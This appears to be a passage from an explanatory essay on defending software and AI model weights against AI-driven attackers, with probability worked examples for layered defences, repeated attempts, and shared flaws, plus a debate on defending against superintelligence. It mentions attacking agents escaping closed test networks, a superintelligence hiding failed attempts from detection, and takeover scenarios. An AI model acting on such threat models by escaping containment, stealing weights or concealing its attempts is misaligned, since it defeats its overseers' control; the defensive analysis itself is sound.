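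Defenders also have to keep renewing their security as models improve. Schneier points out that newer models will attack the software that older models wrote. An owner who thoroughly searched all their code for flaws with last year's best model would have to search it again with this year's.

### Training an attacker to help the defence

Defenders can build a strong attacker to learn what one could do, and *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that they have no choice. Attackers used to depend on human labour, so they had to choose between attacking a few valuable targets and making crude attacks on many. An AI agent can try thousands of targets with a separate plan for each, and a criminal can make money even if most attempts fail. Refusals and filters don't stop someone who runs a model privately and retrains it.

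The researchers propose training agents by trial and error on realistic attacks in closed practice networks. Developers would keep these attacking agents inside the networks and record everything they do, then use the records to train and release other agents that only find and repair flaws.

In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues considered the objection that criminals might be slow to adopt unreliable AI agents. The PaperCut campaign has since refuted it. A stronger objection is that an attacking agent is dangerous if it escapes or someone steals it, and a closed practice network may not contain it. OpenAI's models broke out of such a test in July.

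An attacker that defenders build to train their AI against also can't show them what a much stronger one would do. Nine rounds of such training didn't protect KataGo, a Go-playing AI, from a new attacker. Against a superintelligence, this training would remove only the easier ways in, and defenders would need other protection for the rest.

### How much layers of defence help

Owners rarely depend on a single defence. Suppose that an attacker has to get past four layers to copy a model's weights: the program that receives requests, the operating system's separation between programs, the internal network's access rules, and the hardware that guards the weights. If the layers are independent and the attacker passes each with probability *p*, the whole attack succeeds with probability *p*^4:

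```
p = 0.3:   0.3^4 = 0.0081, or 0.8%
p = 0.8:   0.8^4 = 0.4096, or 41%
```

A stronger attacker who raises the chance of breaching each layer from 30% to 80% is less than three times as likely to breach any single layer, but about 50 times as likely to breach all four. The owner would need 22 layers of the same quality in total to bring the chance of a full breach back down to the original 0.8%. The eight layers in RAND's level 5 would leave this attacker with a 17% chance.

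Attackers can also try more than once. Lohn's list includes the argument that an attacker has to get past every defence, which is true of a single attempt, and the argument that an attacker needs only one success, which is true of a series of attempts.

Detection decides how long the series lasts. Let *s* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that a failed attempt leads the owner to find the attacker and shut them out for good. The attacker otherwise tries again, with the same chances as before. The chance of getting in eventually is then

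```
s / (s + (1 − s) × q)
```

| Chance of passing each layer | One attempt | Repeated attempts, if 10% of failures end the attack | Repeated attempts, if 50% of failures end the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 87% | 58% |

If the owner never detects a failure, an attacker at either skill level eventually gets in. Good detection helps a lot against the weaker attacker, but the stronger one often succeeds before anyone notices a mistake. A superintelligence would probably also hide its failures better, which would lower *q*.

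Low odds may not discourage a thief either. If each attempt cost $1,280, the price of one Linux exploit in OpenAI's test, and had a 0.8% chance of success, a thief would spend about $158,000 on average to steal a model that cost $100 million to train.

Finally, layers protect only the route they are on. Suppose an attacker had ten separate routes to the weights, such as through suppliers or employees, and each route had four such layers. If the attacker tried every route once, the chance that at least one attempt would succeed is about 8%. For the attacker in the example who passes 80% of layers, it would be over 99%. otto.barten and Martin apply a similar idea to the whole world in their essay: if an attacker can win in one area, and that area is enough to take over, strong defences everywhere else don't help.

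### One flaw behind every layer

The calculation multiplies the four probabilities, which is correct only if success at one layer doesn't make the next one easier. Layers that share software may not meet this condition. If the request program, the access rules and the hardware controls all rely on the same operating system, one flaw in it may let an attacker past all three.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the weaker attacker has such an exploit. The chance of success rises from 0.8% to

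```
0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0081 = 0.058, or 5.8%
```

The shared flaw now accounts for most of the danger, so a fifth layer on the same operating system would hardly help. The owner would do better to put one layer on a different system with a different origin, like the paired encryption devices in the draft for level 5. But even different products may contain the same public library, or code from the same AI model. Lohn notes that if one model writes much of the world's software, it may repeat a weakness in many places.

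Shared software matters even more when many systems are at risk. Imagine 100 companies, each with four independent layers that the weaker attacker passes with a probability of 0.3. One attempt on each company breaks into at least one of them with a probability of

```
1 − (1 − 0.0081)^100 = 0.56, or 56%
```

In this example, each company has a more than 99% chance of avoiding a break-in, but it is more likely than not that at least one company in the group will suffer one. To bring the group's risk down to 1%, every company would have to cut the attacker's chance of getting through each layer from 30% to 10%.

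If all 100 companies use the same operating system, and the attacker again has a 5% chance of an exploit that opens every layer, the probability of at least one break-in rises only from 56% to 58%. But the probability of losing all 100 companies rises from practically zero with independent defences to at least 5%.

Shared flaws are another reason one system is easier to protect than all of them. A single owner can choose unusual software, but someone trying to protect everyone has to deal with flaws that thousands of owners share.

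### What would count as winning

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people can measure, such as how far one company's models are ahead of another's and how long a flaw stays open after someone finds it. If leads stay at a few months and repairs take days, Buterin's expectations look reasonable, at least for well-run software. If one company gets a year ahead, or repairs still take months, Kokotajlo's worries carry more weight. Whether the second-best AI would be trustworthy is also a factual question, but it is much harder to answer in advance.

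Even if everyone agreed on these facts, they would still disagree about how well a defense must work. Byrnes set a very demanding standard because one out-of-control AI that succeeds anywhere could be a disaster for the whole world. Buterin accepted much less than a clean victory, arguing that an AI already in a comfortable position might not attack if the attack would probably fail at least in part.

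Kokotajlo accepted that such defences might prevent a sudden, total defeat. But he pointed out that even if France's power grid and network could resist superintelligent hacking, the country could still lose a war to an AI with a huge army of robots.

The owner of an AI system also has to decide which losses are bearable. If the system faces 100 separate attacks and stops each one with a probability of 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The defence has worked well if the result is a few hours offline, but the owner can never undo the theft of a copy of the weights.

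A defence could also be judged by how long it holds. Seth Herd, commenting on the essay by otto.barten and Martin, called such defences a stopgap that would improve safety for months to years but wouldn't really work against a superintelligence. That is a failure for someone who wants permanent safety, but it may be enough for a company that only needs to hold out until it has a stronger AI of its own, which it expects within a year.
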